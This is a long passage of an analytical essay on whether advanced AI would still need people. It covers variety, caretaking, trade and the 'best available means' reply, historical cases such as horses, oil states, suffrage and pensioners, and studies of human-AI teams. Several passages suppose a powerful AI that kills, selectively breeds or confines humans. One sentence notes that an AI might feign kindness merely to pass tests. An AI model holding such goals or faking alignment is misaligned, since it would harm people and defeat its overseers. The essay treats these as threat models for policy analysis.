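The argument therefore fails once an AI can predict people well enough for its own purposes, or sooner if it can learn more from something else. Predicting whole societies might take an extremely capable system, but an AI could also store what it knows about people and then do without them. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, estimates that a few milligrams of advanced computer hardware could hold this information.

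### Variety

*Instrumental Convergence and human extinction*, a post on an online forum, argues that a superhuman AI whose only goal is to learn and grow would protect people because they offer diversity, creativity and new challenges. Musk likewise told Patel that a few more identical robots would add less than humanity does.

The argument that an advanced AI would need people is most plausible when it is about catching the AI's mistakes. A thousand copies of one model may all overlook a design flaw that an engineer would notice, because the copies share the same blind spots. An AI that knew this would have a selfish reason to ask for a human opinion.

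*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a superintelligence wouldn't need people for variety, because it could design many kinds of AI mind that could differ from each other far more than people do and use less energy. This seems right for a superintelligence, but a weaker AI might struggle to do it, because systems trained on similar data can share faults that none of them detects. AI could therefore need people for variety until it can build minds whose mistakes are independent of its own.

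Even then, an AI's need for human reviewers would protect few people. If reviewers each miss half of all flaws and their mistakes are independent, ten of them together miss about one flaw in a thousand, and twenty miss about one in a million. An AI might benefit from human reviewers with many different backgrounds, but it would soon have enough of them.

### Caretakers and backups

People still keep AI running. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that AI needs electricity from power plants that people operate, so "murdering all humans is suicide" for an AI that still depends on them. *The AI apocalypse myth*, an earlier post by the writer who made the variety argument, compares an AI that kills everyone to people trying to eradicate the mitochondria that power their cells.

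This is the strongest of the four arguments for AI as it exists now, but it stops applying once AI no longer needs people. Readers of the post pointed out that Uber needed its drivers and still tried to develop driverless cars. The author agreed that AI will one day not need people, but argued that it might be compassionate by then. That reply rests on the hope that AI will value people for their own sake rather than for their usefulness.

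An AI would stop needing human caretakers once it became self-sufficient. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra describes such an AI as one that could keep running if a plague killed every human. It would even have to mine quartz and make new chips from it.

A self-sufficient AI might still want people as a backup. A blogger who writes as A. Nobody suggests that a severe solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse could disable computers and robots at the same time but leave people able to improvise repairs. A. Nobody considers this scenario unlikely and concedes that the AI would not truly need people, since it could probably design a better backup itself.

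A hypothetical example shows how little protection this might give. Suppose an AI values its future at $1,000 trillion. Each year there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that disables all its machines, and people would have a 1 in 10 chance of restoring them. Keeping people would then be worth $1 billion a year to the AI, enough to support 100,000 people at $10,000 each. If those people had more than a one-in-a-million chance each year of destroying the AI in a revolt, it would do better without them.

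The backup argument could hold for longer than the caretaker argument, but only until the AI has machines that would survive the same disaster, perhaps deep underground or on another planet.

### Partners in tasks that AI does badly

Alexey Turchin addresses his paper to future AI systems and tries to persuade them not to kill people. He suggests that people could be useful workers, for example at sorting rubbish, because human bodies heal, reproduce and use little energy, but he admits that advanced machines could do that job more cheaply. He adds that an AI could also study people to learn how civilisations produce AI, which could help it predict the alien AIs it may meet. It might discover other uses for people later, and extinction would be hard to reverse.

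Turchin argues that even a tiny benefit would be enough reason for an AI to preserve people, because doing so would take few resources. Space habitats for all of humanity would take about 100 billion tonnes of material, or roughly 10 tonnes per person. That is less than one part in 100 billion of the easily reached solid matter in the inner solar system. But this calculation assumes that people move off Earth, and Turchin accepts that preserving the planet as well would take far more of the AI's resources. He estimates a chance of around 1 per cent that his message will make an unsafe AI safer.

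The possibility that people will prove useful in some unknown way gives an AI a reason to delay killing them, but that reason weakens as the AI learns what it can do without them. The argument that an AI needs people as partners in a known task stops applying when the AI can do the task itself with fewer resources than people use. This could happen early for translation and much later for delicate manual work.

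### Trade with ants

The researcher Katja Grace disputes a common objection to partnership between people and AI, which is that people don't trade with ants. She thinks the comparison underrates ants, which could do many things people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing pests off crops or leaving a kitchen. She roughly estimates that a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day. Light cleaning by a person in the United States costs about $35 an hour.

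Grace argues that trade between people and ants fails because people can't tell ants what they want, and ants can't understand an offer or keep to an agreement. AI systems can talk to people, so this obstacle would not arise. Being very weak therefore doesn't make a creature useless to a stronger one.

One objection is that a shared language might not be enough to make trade possible. An ant that could speak still could not understand most of what people want done, and people might be equally unable to follow a superintelligence's instructions. Grace replies that a simple trade needs few shared ideas. If ants could understand that they would get a plate of honey for leaving the house, both sides would gain.

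A stronger objection is that people cannot build robots as small and cheap as ants, whereas a superintelligence might be able to build something better than a person for any job it had. Grace accepts much of this. She says that at some point people will be less useful to AI than talking ants could be to us, although she expects people to keep some niche uses for a while. Her argument shows that a large gap in power does not end trade by itself, but not that trade would survive unlimited progress. It therefore fits the case for a halt rather well, since the aim of a halt would be to prolong the period in which people are still useful.

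Schmidhuber offered a different reassurance in an interview with BCG, saying that people are not very interested in ants but do not kill them for being less intelligent. Such indifference would not protect people if the AI wanted something they depend on. People destroy ants' nests when they build roads, and an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would freeze the Earth even if it had nothing against the inhabitants.

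### The best available means

*If Anyone Builds It* replies to arguments of this kind in general that people would have to be the best way for an AI to get what it wants, not just one way. Its *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* gives the example of an AI that loves symmetry. One might expect this AI to keep people because they have symmetrical bodies and make symmetrical car wheels, but by this reasoning they would also have to be the best way for it to get symmetry.

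The example fails in three places. The AI could rearrange the atoms in people, or in their factories, into more symmetrical things. If it specifically wanted symmetrical people, it could clone the most symmetrical person instead of keeping everyone who is alive today. And it could fit more clones into cramped farms than into houses with gardens.

The first step assumes very advanced technology. If Anyone Builds It argues that including people helps with almost no problems "once you're a superintelligence", but its farm animal examples show what happens without such technology. Farmers keep hens because nobody has a more efficient way to make eggs, and cattle survive in large numbers partly because synthetic meat is still difficult to make. An AI whose progress had stopped early enough would likewise still need people, because it could not yet build anything better. The reply therefore supports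 premise 2, that more capable AI will replace what people supply, but does not challenge premise 4.

The other two steps, selective breeding and confinement, need much less technology. Farmers bred hens to lay faster long before anyone understood genetics, and confining them took only a cage. A halt would not stop an AI that already had power over people from selecting the most useful ones and confining them. The reply is therefore a serious objection to the claim that needed people would live well, though it does not refute the claim that a halt could keep people needed.

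The reply also assumes that an AI will look for the most efficient way to achieve its goals as fully as possible. An AI with modest goals might keep an arrangement that already works, especially if replacing people would take years of building. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that there are far more possible futures in which AI does something else than futures in which it maintains a flourishing human civilisation. That is true, but these futures need not be equally likely. Developers train AI on human writing and select for behaviour they like, which may make some goals much more common than others. This is a reason to hope that AI will care about people, but it does not make people more useful to AI.

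### Useful but badly treated

The symbiosis posts use farming as a hopeful example, because cows, pigs and chickens no longer have to find their own food. In a comment on *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction*, a reader replied by describing how farmers treat animals they need. They starve ageing hens to get more eggs, put male chicks into a grinder at birth because males will never lay, and have bred turkeys too heavy to stand. The reader feared that an AI might breed people "smart enough to fix AI without being smart enough to fight it".

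Slavery is an example of this among people. An owner who needs a slave's work has a reason to keep the slave alive, but the same need is also a reason to capture people and prevent them from escaping.

Being needed can therefore have very different effects on whether people survive, whether they live well and whether they are free:

- *Being kept alive* requires only that a person be worth more to the AI alive than dead. It protects as many people as the AI can use and no more.
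- *Being treated well* requires either that good treatment improve the work or that people be able to withhold it. A nurse can resign and work for another hospital, which gives the first hospital a reason to pay properly. A hen has no other farm to go to.
- *Being free* requires that the AI be unable to get the same benefit from people under its control, or that somebody be strong enough to stop it from controlling them.

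The caretakers A. Nobody describes would have the first two but not the third. According to A. Nobody, the AI would keep as few people as it could, control their births, and raise them to see it as their only source of security. It would make them comfortable because contented people are less likely to rebel, and because breeding or drugging them into obedience might make them worse at improvising in an emergency. The ban on having children freely could still provoke resistance, in A. Nobody's view.

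The information argument may be even less reassuring. In the same discussion of symbiosis, another reader suggested that a curious AI would soon learn what there is to know about happy people and then put them into new and terrible situations. Fortune made a similar point about Musk's theory by citing Harlan Ellison's story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, in which a computer keeps five survivors alive to torture them.

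Of the benefits people might offer an AI, only variety gives it a reason to leave them some freedom. If it wants independent criticism, it gains nothing from people who have learned to agree with it. But it could get that criticism from a small, confined community whose members argue freely.

A halt could still serve a purpose despite these examples, because people, unlike livestock, have votes, courts and rival employers. Halting while people still have these would preserve much more than their usefulness, though much of their protection would then come from the votes and courts.

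### Protection that does not depend on usefulness

People could be safe without being useful if AI valued them for their own sake. *If Anyone Builds It* concludes that an AI must care about people "at least a little" to keep them alive and well, just as the pressure to improve conditions for hens comes from people who care about hens as well as eggs.

An AI that cared only a little about people might still give them a great deal. Turchin calculates that an AI that controlled a galaxy could spend one millionth of its resources on people and still give them the energy of 100,000 stars. But the kind of care also matters. Musk told Patel that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them. Patel asked whether that was the best people could hope for. A reserve keeps chimpanzees alive and may keep them well, but they have no say over its boundaries.

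To rely on this protection, developers would have to get an AI to care about people themselves rather than things that accompany their welfare in training, such as smiles or approval. That concern would have to last as the AI grew more capable and helped to build its successors. Developers would also need to confirm it before the AI became too powerful to correct. Optimists point out that language models learn from many examples of human sympathy and often respond with apparent kindness. A supporter of a halt would answer that an AI that aimed only to pass its tests would respond the same way, and that even a small amount of lasting, genuine concern may be almost as hard to produce as full alignment.

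Enforceable rights could also protect people who had nothing to sell. A right to an income, or to land that no data centre may buy, would let them live without work. Someone must have both the power and a reason to enforce such a right. Courts and voters might be enough when the threat comes from a company or a government. But the institutional version of the halt argument holds that officials listen to citizens mainly because the state needs their work and taxes. If so, the right may weaken just when people come to depend on it.

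If an AI were stronger than any police force, only other AI systems could enforce property rights against it. They might protect human property because a system that robs people could rob other AI systems next. But they could also agree to respect each other's property and take what people own.

People have the most power to secure such rights while their work is still valuable. Legislators would therefore have to act before the danger was obvious, bind later governments and reach agreement with other countries. Supporters of a halt have good reason to doubt that all this will happen in time, because developers can release a more capable model in months, while a treaty may take a decade. This doubt is the main support for premise 3.

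Some readers will object to the whole approach, because a person's worth should not depend on being needed. Immanuel Kant wrote that anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, but that a person has dignity and so has no equivalent. Asking whether people are the best available means treats them as replaceable, and so, in Kant's terms, as having a price.

The objection counts against a policy of keeping people useful, though it does not refute the prediction that an AI will consider the price. If people's safety depends on their usefulness, infants and people too ill to work are safe only while useful people insist on protecting them. Governments would also have a reason to preserve exhausting or dangerous jobs that machines could do, because those jobs would help protect everyone. With reliable rights to an income and to political power, people could give up such jobs without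 losing their safety.

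## What happened to groups whose work was no longer needed

Premise 1 of the halt argument is that powerful people and institutions treat others well only while they need something from them. No society has yet stopped needing people, so the historical evidence comes from partial cases. Engines replaced working horses, some governments rely on oil revenue instead of taxes, and many people receive support although nobody needs their work.

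### Horses

The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, according to *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2015). It peaked at more than 25 million in 1920, according to figures that the historian Matthew Lowenstein compiled and discussed in an interview for Stanford's Hoover Institution. By 1960 about three million horses remained, roughly 88 per cent fewer than at the peak.

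For most of the nineteenth century, new machines created work for horses. *Learning More from Horse Employment History*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the example of the Liverpool to Manchester railway, which reduced the number of coaches running between the cities from twenty-nine a day in early 1830 to one by 1833. But railways also brought far more people and goods to the stations, and horses had to carry them the rest of the way. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In 1900, a prediction that machines would make horses useless would have gone against decades of evidence.

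The internal combustion engine was different because it eventually did almost everything a horse could do. The first petrol tractors were too big to weed between rows of growing crops, and one tractor maker told farmers in a 1915 booklet that they would always have to keep some horses for light jobs. A general-purpose tractor that could weed between rows did not go on sale until 1924, and in 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor.

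Horses still had a comparative advantage in some farm work, but the value of that work fell below the cost of keeping them. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because farms that switched to tractors needed less of it. The cost of stables, vets and the farmer's own time probably did not fall as much. People could face the same difficulty if AI made food cheap but left land and housing expensive.

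The economist Wassily Leontief made the comparison between workers and horses famous. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor in production, just as horses had on the farm. He had already used horses in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) to criticise the usual measure of productivity, which divides output by hours of work. If a farm replaces nine of its ten horses with tractors and brings in the same harvest, output per horse rises tenfold, even if the farmer is about to sell the last horse. High output per worker is therefore poor evidence that an employer needs the workers.

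Leontief's forecast has not come true so far. In 1982 he worried that American unemployment was rising from one business cycle to the next, and it passed 10 per cent that September. *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) points out that the rate then fell to 5.5 per cent or less in several later periods. New technology instead harmed workers by disrupting careers and making wages more unequal. This is good evidence against Leontief's timing but weaker evidence against his comparison of workers to horses, because horses also benefited from new machines until one arrived that could replace them in general.

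### What the surviving horses show

Many farmers were fond of their horses and kept the old ones after buying a tractor. In 1940 the number of horses and mules on American farms fell by 314,000. Federally inspected plants slaughtered about 19,000, or 6 per cent of that decline. The share rose later in the decade but stayed below half. Much of the decline must have come from animals dying and farmers breeding few replacements. Owners can thus treat every animal kindly while the population collapses, and Kaczynski expected the same to happen to people under a humane elite.

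Horses now race, give pony rides or live with people who like them. The American horse industry estimates the population at around seven million, although the older figures counted farm animals and are not strictly comparable. Americans therefore keep perhaps a quarter as many horses for sport and affection as they once kept for work, even though the country has become far richer.

People value horses, but not enough to set aside huge amounts of land forever to grow their feed. Lowenstein expects an AI with its own goals to treat the land people need in the same way, even if it likes them.

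The example of horses does not support premise 1 in its strict form, however, because their usefulness determined how many horses there were but had much less to do with how well each one lived. A cab horse in 1900 might be worked until it collapsed, even though it was useful, and a retired pony today may live in comfort without being useful at all.

Lowenstein comes closer than most writers to the full argument for a halt. He argues from what happened when horses stopped being useful that governments should consider dramatically slowing or halting advances in sophisticated AI. But his reason is that he thinks very powerful AI would probably be deadly, and he doesn't propose stopping at a level where people would still be useful, which premise 4 requires.

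### Why people may fare better than horses

The economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives three reasons to think people will avoid the same fate.

Tabarrok first argues that engines were nearly perfect substitutes for horses, whereas AI is not one for people. Two kinds of worker are perfect substitutes if one can replace the other at the same rate in every task. To be a perfect substitute for people, an AI system that does the work of ten programmers would also have to be able to do the work of ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one kind of worker can replace another. It is infinite for perfect substitutes and just under 2 for workers with and without a degree. Tabarrok thinks AI differs from people much more than graduates differ from non-graduates. An engine was about a hundred times better than a horse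 at every task horses did, so the horse had no task left to specialise in.

The history of the tractor weakens this point. Early tractors were poor substitutes for horses and became good ones over about thirty years of small improvements. Further progress could likewise remove the unevenness in AI's abilities. Tabarrok also accepts that specialising would let people produce more but might not raise their pay, because AI could make what they produce too cheap.

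His second reason is that people, unlike horses, can use tools and machinery. Food is far cheaper than it was, but farmers still earn a living because machines let each of them produce much more. This will help people for as long as a person with a machine does better than the machine alone. In the discussion below the essay on horse employment, its author sketched a simple model in which workers can keep their wages if the technology that assists them improves fast enough relative to full automation. If it improves by 1 or 2 per cent a year and full automation improves by 10 per cent or more, human labour eventually becomes obsolete.

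Tabarrok's third reason is ownership. Horses owned nothing, and the people who grew richer from tractors spent the money on things horses could not provide. People own AI, and he expects them to spend much of the gain on what other people provide, such as restaurant service and health care. But Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's estimate that the poorer half of a population generally owns little more than 5 per cent of its wealth. Someone in that half is closer to the horse's position than the population's average wealth suggests.

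Tabarrok also describes what would prove him wrong. He would worry, for example, if the raw intelligence of AI stagnated while robots made great progress. Fairly expensive robots of human-like intelligence could then replace many workers without adding much to technology or income in general. A halt that froze the most advanced models but left robotics alone could produce something like this.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee add two differences between people and horses that are unrelated to work: people can vote, and they can revolt. Alaskan voters approved, by two to one, a constitutional amendment that set up a fund from oil revenue. The fund paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014. Brynjolfsson and McAfee also doubt that people would accept their fate without protest, as horses did.

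Both advantages have failed to protect some groups of workers. Britain had roughly 240,000 handloom weavers in the 1820s and only a few thousand by the 1860s, after factories adopted the power loom. Few weavers could vote, and Parliament rejected their requests for a minimum wage. When the Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, the government sent thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Many weavers spent the rest of their lives in poverty, but their children could find other work because mines, railways and factories still needed people. The institutional version of the halt argument is about a future with no such work left.

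### How dependence protects people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues explain why no longer being needed would matter even to people who never lose an income. In their account, institutions stop depending on people for one kind of participation after another.

Firms pay wages because they need workers, and workers spend those wages, which gives other firms a reason to produce food, homes and films. If AI does the work, a growing share of income goes to whoever owns the AI, and firms produce more of what those owners want. Suppose wages fall from 60 per cent of an economy's income to 10 per cent. Nurses then have less to spend, so a builder who once made flats for them may earn more by putting up data centres, even though nobody has decided to neglect the nurses.

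A government that taxes wages collects more when its citizens are healthy, educated and employed, so schools and hospitals partly pay for themselves. It also needs people's cooperation, because taxing millions of unwilling citizens is expensive. If most revenue came from a few AI companies, the government would have more reason to look after those companies, and spending on citizens would no longer increase its revenue.

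Military service and policing give people a different kind of influence. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers granted rights and representation while bargaining with their subjects for money and soldiers. Rulers also need their soldiers to obey. In February 1917 the Tsar's government fell within days after soldiers in Petrograd refused to keep firing at crowds and joined them. Autonomous weapons would have no family ties to a crowd that might lead them to refuse, so a government that controlled enough of them could survive without the consent of its army or anyone else.

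Each loss makes the others harder to resist. Citizens might use the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If the lobbying works, they replace more workers and have more to spend. AI may also give governments much greater influence over culture, which would make it harder for people to organise. A firm or country that keeps people in roles AI could fill may also lose to a competitor that does not.

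Each step is plausible on its own, and the incentives behind the first two are already visible. But for the account to hold, rulers must come to depend less on the people they rule, and that dependence must have been the main reason institutions served people. Custom, religion, law and ordinary sympathy might have mattered as much. Countries that depend less than others on their citizens offer a partial test.

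### The comparison with oil states

The main evidence in *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) comes from rentier states, countries whose governments live mostly on income from a resource, such as oil, instead of taxing what their citizens produce. Many of these countries suffer from the "resource curse", meaning they grow more slowly, and leave more of their people poor, than countries with more varied economies.

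Drago and Laine think advanced AI will be more like oil than like the plough or the computer. It takes a lot of capital to develop, a few companies and governments are likely to control it, and they can earn money from it without employing many people. Drago and Laine say powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in money and because people can threaten those organisations' hold on power. AI would remove the first reason. A government may then stop funding schools, even if every parent would prefer a human teacher, because an educated population no longer brings in revenue.

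They expect the effect to be stronger with AI than with oil. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, and it has a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out. AI could staff the ministries and army, and it doesn't run out. Governments are still far from relying on income from AI, since taxes on companies of all kinds supplied only 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, also examines how AI could concentrate the economy and break democratic institutions, but calls this a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but would be very bad.

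The most striking examples are also the least reliable. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has minerals worth more than $24 trillion, yet an estimated 73.5 per cent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But the country has also suffered colonial rule, dictatorship and repeated wars, any of which could explain the poverty.

Larger comparisons disagree on whether oil harms democracy. Michael Ross compared 113 countries using data from 1971 to 1997 and found a strong link between oil exports and authoritarian rule, inside and outside the Middle East. He later calculated that oil-producing states were about 50 per cent more likely than others to have an autocratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that countries with oil may differ from countries without it in many other ways, so they followed individual countries over time, using records that go back as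 far as 1800. They found that countries generally did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and some results pointed to a slight benefit.

Ross and Jørgen Andersen re-examined the long records and argued that the harm began in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil, and governments took most of it only after they nationalised the industry. If Andersen and Ross are right, the result fits Drago and Laine's theory rather well, because oil should change a government's incentives only once the government receives the money. But a pattern that appears in only one period may also have causes specific to that period, such as the Cold War.

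How democratic a country was before it found oil also seems to matter. Drago and Laine cite research by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both desperately poor in 1970. Each then had one autocratic ruler for decades, and each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. Neither ruler needed his citizens' taxes, so something else must explain the difference.

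Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made this comparison, think that rulers who faced a credible threat of revolt spent oil money on welfare to keep the population quiet, while rulers who felt safe kept it for themselves. On this account, people in Oman were better off because they could threaten the government, even though it had little need for their work. The models of conflict between people and AI gave a similar result, in which an AI leaves people alone if it would lose too much by fighting them.

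Drago and Laine doubt that this protection would survive advanced AI. A frightened government can return to repression once the threat has passed, AI surveillance could detect most plots, and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an uprising. If they are right, replacing soldiers and police would harm people's standing more than replacing office workers would. A halt intended to preserve people's political influence would then need to cover military and surveillance systems first, including many that are less capable than the best chatbots.

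### The spread of the vote

The history of voting is another test of the claim that rulers share power with people they need. Britain appears to confirm it. In 1918, after the country had depended for four years on mass armies and women's factory work, Parliament expanded the electorate from about eight million to 21 million by giving the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30.

The details fit less well, because people could be useful to the state for a very long time without gaining a share in running it. Many of the women who had filled shells in munitions factories were in their twenties and still could not vote. Prussia conscripted its young men from 1814, but until 1918 its voting system gave the richest twentieth or so of voters as much weight as the poorest four-fifths. Swiss women worked and paid taxes for generations before they won the vote in national elections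 in 1971.

Economists disagree about why elites extended the vote. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that the rich did so because they feared revolution. They reasoned that the rich could withdraw a promise of higher wages or poor relief once unrest ended, whereas the vote gave the poor lasting power to enforce it. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested this on European countries between 1820 and 1938, using uprisings in neighbouring countries as a sign of danger at home, and found that reform was more likely when the danger was greater. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued instead that many of the British elite wanted a wider electorate because politicians who had to please more voters would spend less on favours and more on public goods such as clean water.

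Neither explanation depends directly on the state's need for labour, though work can matter indirectly. Factories brought workers together in cities, where they could organise, and a general strike threatens a government only if the strikers' work is needed. Acemoglu and Robinson's account gives some support for securing lasting rights early, before AI removes the threat of revolt. But it does not show that a halt is necessary, since quick reform would serve the same purpose.

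### People whom others support

Norway is the usual counterexample to the resource curse. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per citizen, and Norwegians are among the healthiest and best-educated people in the world. When the country found oil in the late 1960s, it already had a stable democracy, honest officials and a critical press. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, thinks it is hard to judge how far countries without these advantages could copy Norway's success.

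Norway shows that a government can receive an enormous income from a resource and still share it, but not what happens when a state doesn't need its people. Oil supplies only about 30 per cent of Norway's public revenue, compared with 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Most Norwegian adults work, and the country would stop functioning if they didn't. These nurses, engineers and other taxpayers also decide how to spend the oil money.

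Pensioners are harder to reconcile with premise 1, that good treatment depends on usefulness, because their poverty rate fell while work became less common among them. In 1950 nearly half of American men over 65 were working or looking for work, and by 1990 only about one in six were. The share of Americans over 65 living in poverty fell from 35 per cent in 1959 to about 12 per cent in 1990, mostly because the government raised their pensions.

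Retired people's votes are one likely reason that states support them. Their children would also have to support them if the state did not, and workers want the system to survive until they retire. Each explanation depends on people with influence over the government, and most such people have been workers or relatives of workers.

People commonly value children intrinsically, even though children cannot vote, organise or strike. Children's future work may explain why states pay for schools, but it cannot explain why parents stay up all night with a sick baby, still less why families care for children who will never be able to work.

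Such care protects someone only if those who feel it have enough power to act on it. Between January 1940 and August 1941, the Nazi government murdered about 70,000 patients from German hospitals and care homes, whom its propaganda described as a burden on productive citizens. Many of the victims had families who loved them. In August 1941 Clemens von Galen, the Bishop of Münster, attacked the killings in a sermon and warned that disabled soldiers could be next. Later that month Hitler ordered the gassing programme to end, although doctors went on killing patients less openly. Historians disagree about how much the protests influenced the order, but a government at war had good reason to worry about the loyalty of soldiers and their families. On this interpretation, the patients' best protection was that the state still needed other people who objected to their murder.

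The gentler cases follow the same pattern. Working adults support children and pensioners, and Norwegian voters keep control of the oil money. Even Qatar's comfortable citizens depend on a state that needs migrant labour and the protection of allies. If AI replaced work in general, the supporters would stop being useful at the same time as everyone else. They might keep their power anyway, through property or the vote, but none of these examples can show that they would, because in each one somebody with influence was still needed.

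### Resistance

Handloom weavers and Omani citizens both did something about their situation, or at least made their rulers fear that they might. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios leave out such responses. In his account, the scenarios contain many feedback loops that make matters worse and none that would slow the process, and people appear in them as onlookers while society slides towards catastrophe.

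Jedlička expects organised conflict instead. Workers, companies and investors who depend on AI may form one political bloc, and people who have lost jobs or autonomy may form another. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on the use of AI, and many of the other workers now at risk are skilled professionals who know how to organise. Countries will also respond differently. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how firms use AI. Jedlička therefore doubts that one process would disempower people everywhere. He uses "social singularity" for an abrupt break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI. This break could come before the AI exists.

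This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which nobody fights back, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the Luddites, and the farm workers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s, often had only short-lived direct effects. A writers' strike works because studios need writers. If resistance depends on being needed, it will be strongest early, when losses are small and most people have little reason to join. Differences between countries help only if the more cautious ones can withstand competition from the rest, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

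Jedlička uses historical analogies mainly to notice recurring patterns, and it would be hard to learn more from them here. A single case can refute a claim that something always happens. What happened to horses refutes the claim that a growing economy must find work for every kind of worker, and the treatment of American pensioners refutes the claim that people are treated well only while they are useful. But we can't estimate from cases like these, however many we collect, how likely people are to keep their standing after AI has replaced most work, because every human society in the record needed most of its adults and every ruler with an army needed people to serve in it.

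Dean Ball, who leads a team at OpenAI that studies the long-term future of institutions, draws a more hopeful conclusion from recent experience. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (August 2026), he wrote that the team asks how to restructure a free society so that it preserves individual rights and agency. He opened with James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers", meaning written legal limits, could hold back those who seek power. The same doubt applies equally to a legal right to an income.

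Ball gave a fuller answer in a lecture at Harvard in October, which he adapted the following month as *The Silent Consensus* (2026). The title is his name for a belief he finds widespread in the AI industry, that machines will replace people in running companies and governments. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he despises this belief. He said people hold it because they think the outcome is inevitable, without agreeing that it would be good. He wants people to use AI to expand their own abilities and to develop a positive vision of how their institutions should work alongside it.

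Ball's evidence is that displacement has been slower than expected. He argued that a believer in the silent consensus who was told five or ten years ago about today's AI systems would probably have predicted much higher unemployment and much less human influence than we now see. This counts against confident forecasts of rapid replacement. But slow displacement is also what we would expect at this stage if the horse comparison holds, since the number of horses kept rising for decades after the first railways. The evidence fits both a technology that will go on creating work for people and one that has not yet become a general substitute for them.

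Ball accepted that he might be wrong and said he would change his mind if autonomous AI companies began to beat their human competitors. In that case, The Harvard Crimson reports, he thinks society may have to give up many basic principles of liberalism. He did not propose halting AI to prevent such companies. His hope that people will stay in charge therefore depends partly on whether firms that employ people can compete with autonomous ones.

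## Measurements of how far AI still needs people

Ball's test was whether companies run by AI beat those that employ people, which will happen only once people add less than they cost. Researchers can measure part of what people add by comparing an AI system working alone with the same system working alongside a person. Other researchers have counted how much paid work AI finishes without help, and some AI companies publish figures on the work their models do for them. These measurements don't cover the people who build chip factories and repair power lines, and there is much less evidence about them.

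### Whether a person improves on AI alone

Chess provided some of the earliest evidence that people and computers do best together. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine mattered more than the strength of either partner.

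Many writers kept citing chess as a reason to expect a lasting partnership between people and AI, even as the programs were improving. Human partners were useful for perhaps fifteen years, until they had almost nothing left to correct. In correspondence chess, where players have days to consider each move and may use any program, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They compared combinations of a person and an AI with the person alone, and with whichever of the two did better alone. They measured the differences using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but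 slightly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23).

The result depended on which partner was better. Combining the two raised performance by 0.46 where people outperformed the AI, but adding a person to a stronger AI lowered it by 0.54. A person can improve on a stronger AI only by knowing when to overrule it. If an AI gets 90 diagnoses in 100 right, and a doctor overrules it correctly in five cases and wrongly in seven, the pair gets 88 right. Vaccaro and colleagues found losses mainly where people had to make a decision. There were signs of a gain in creative tasks such as writing, but only about a tenth of the results came from them.

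Later trials in medicine fit this pattern. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Ethan Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 92 doctors to manage five written cases with or without GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it. They scored 0.9 points lower than GPT-4 alone, but the margin of error runs from nine points lower to seven points higher, so the trial was too small to show whether the doctors improved on GPT-4's own performance.

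A written medical case includes the relevant facts, but a real patient may leave some out. Andrew Bean and colleagues tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Given the full text of ten medical scenarios, the AI models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. Members of the public who consulted the models about the same scenarios named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, no better than a control group without AI. Some left out important symptoms, and others ignored good advice. The results suggest that a nurse who knows what to ask could still be useful, unless later models learn to ask the same questions.

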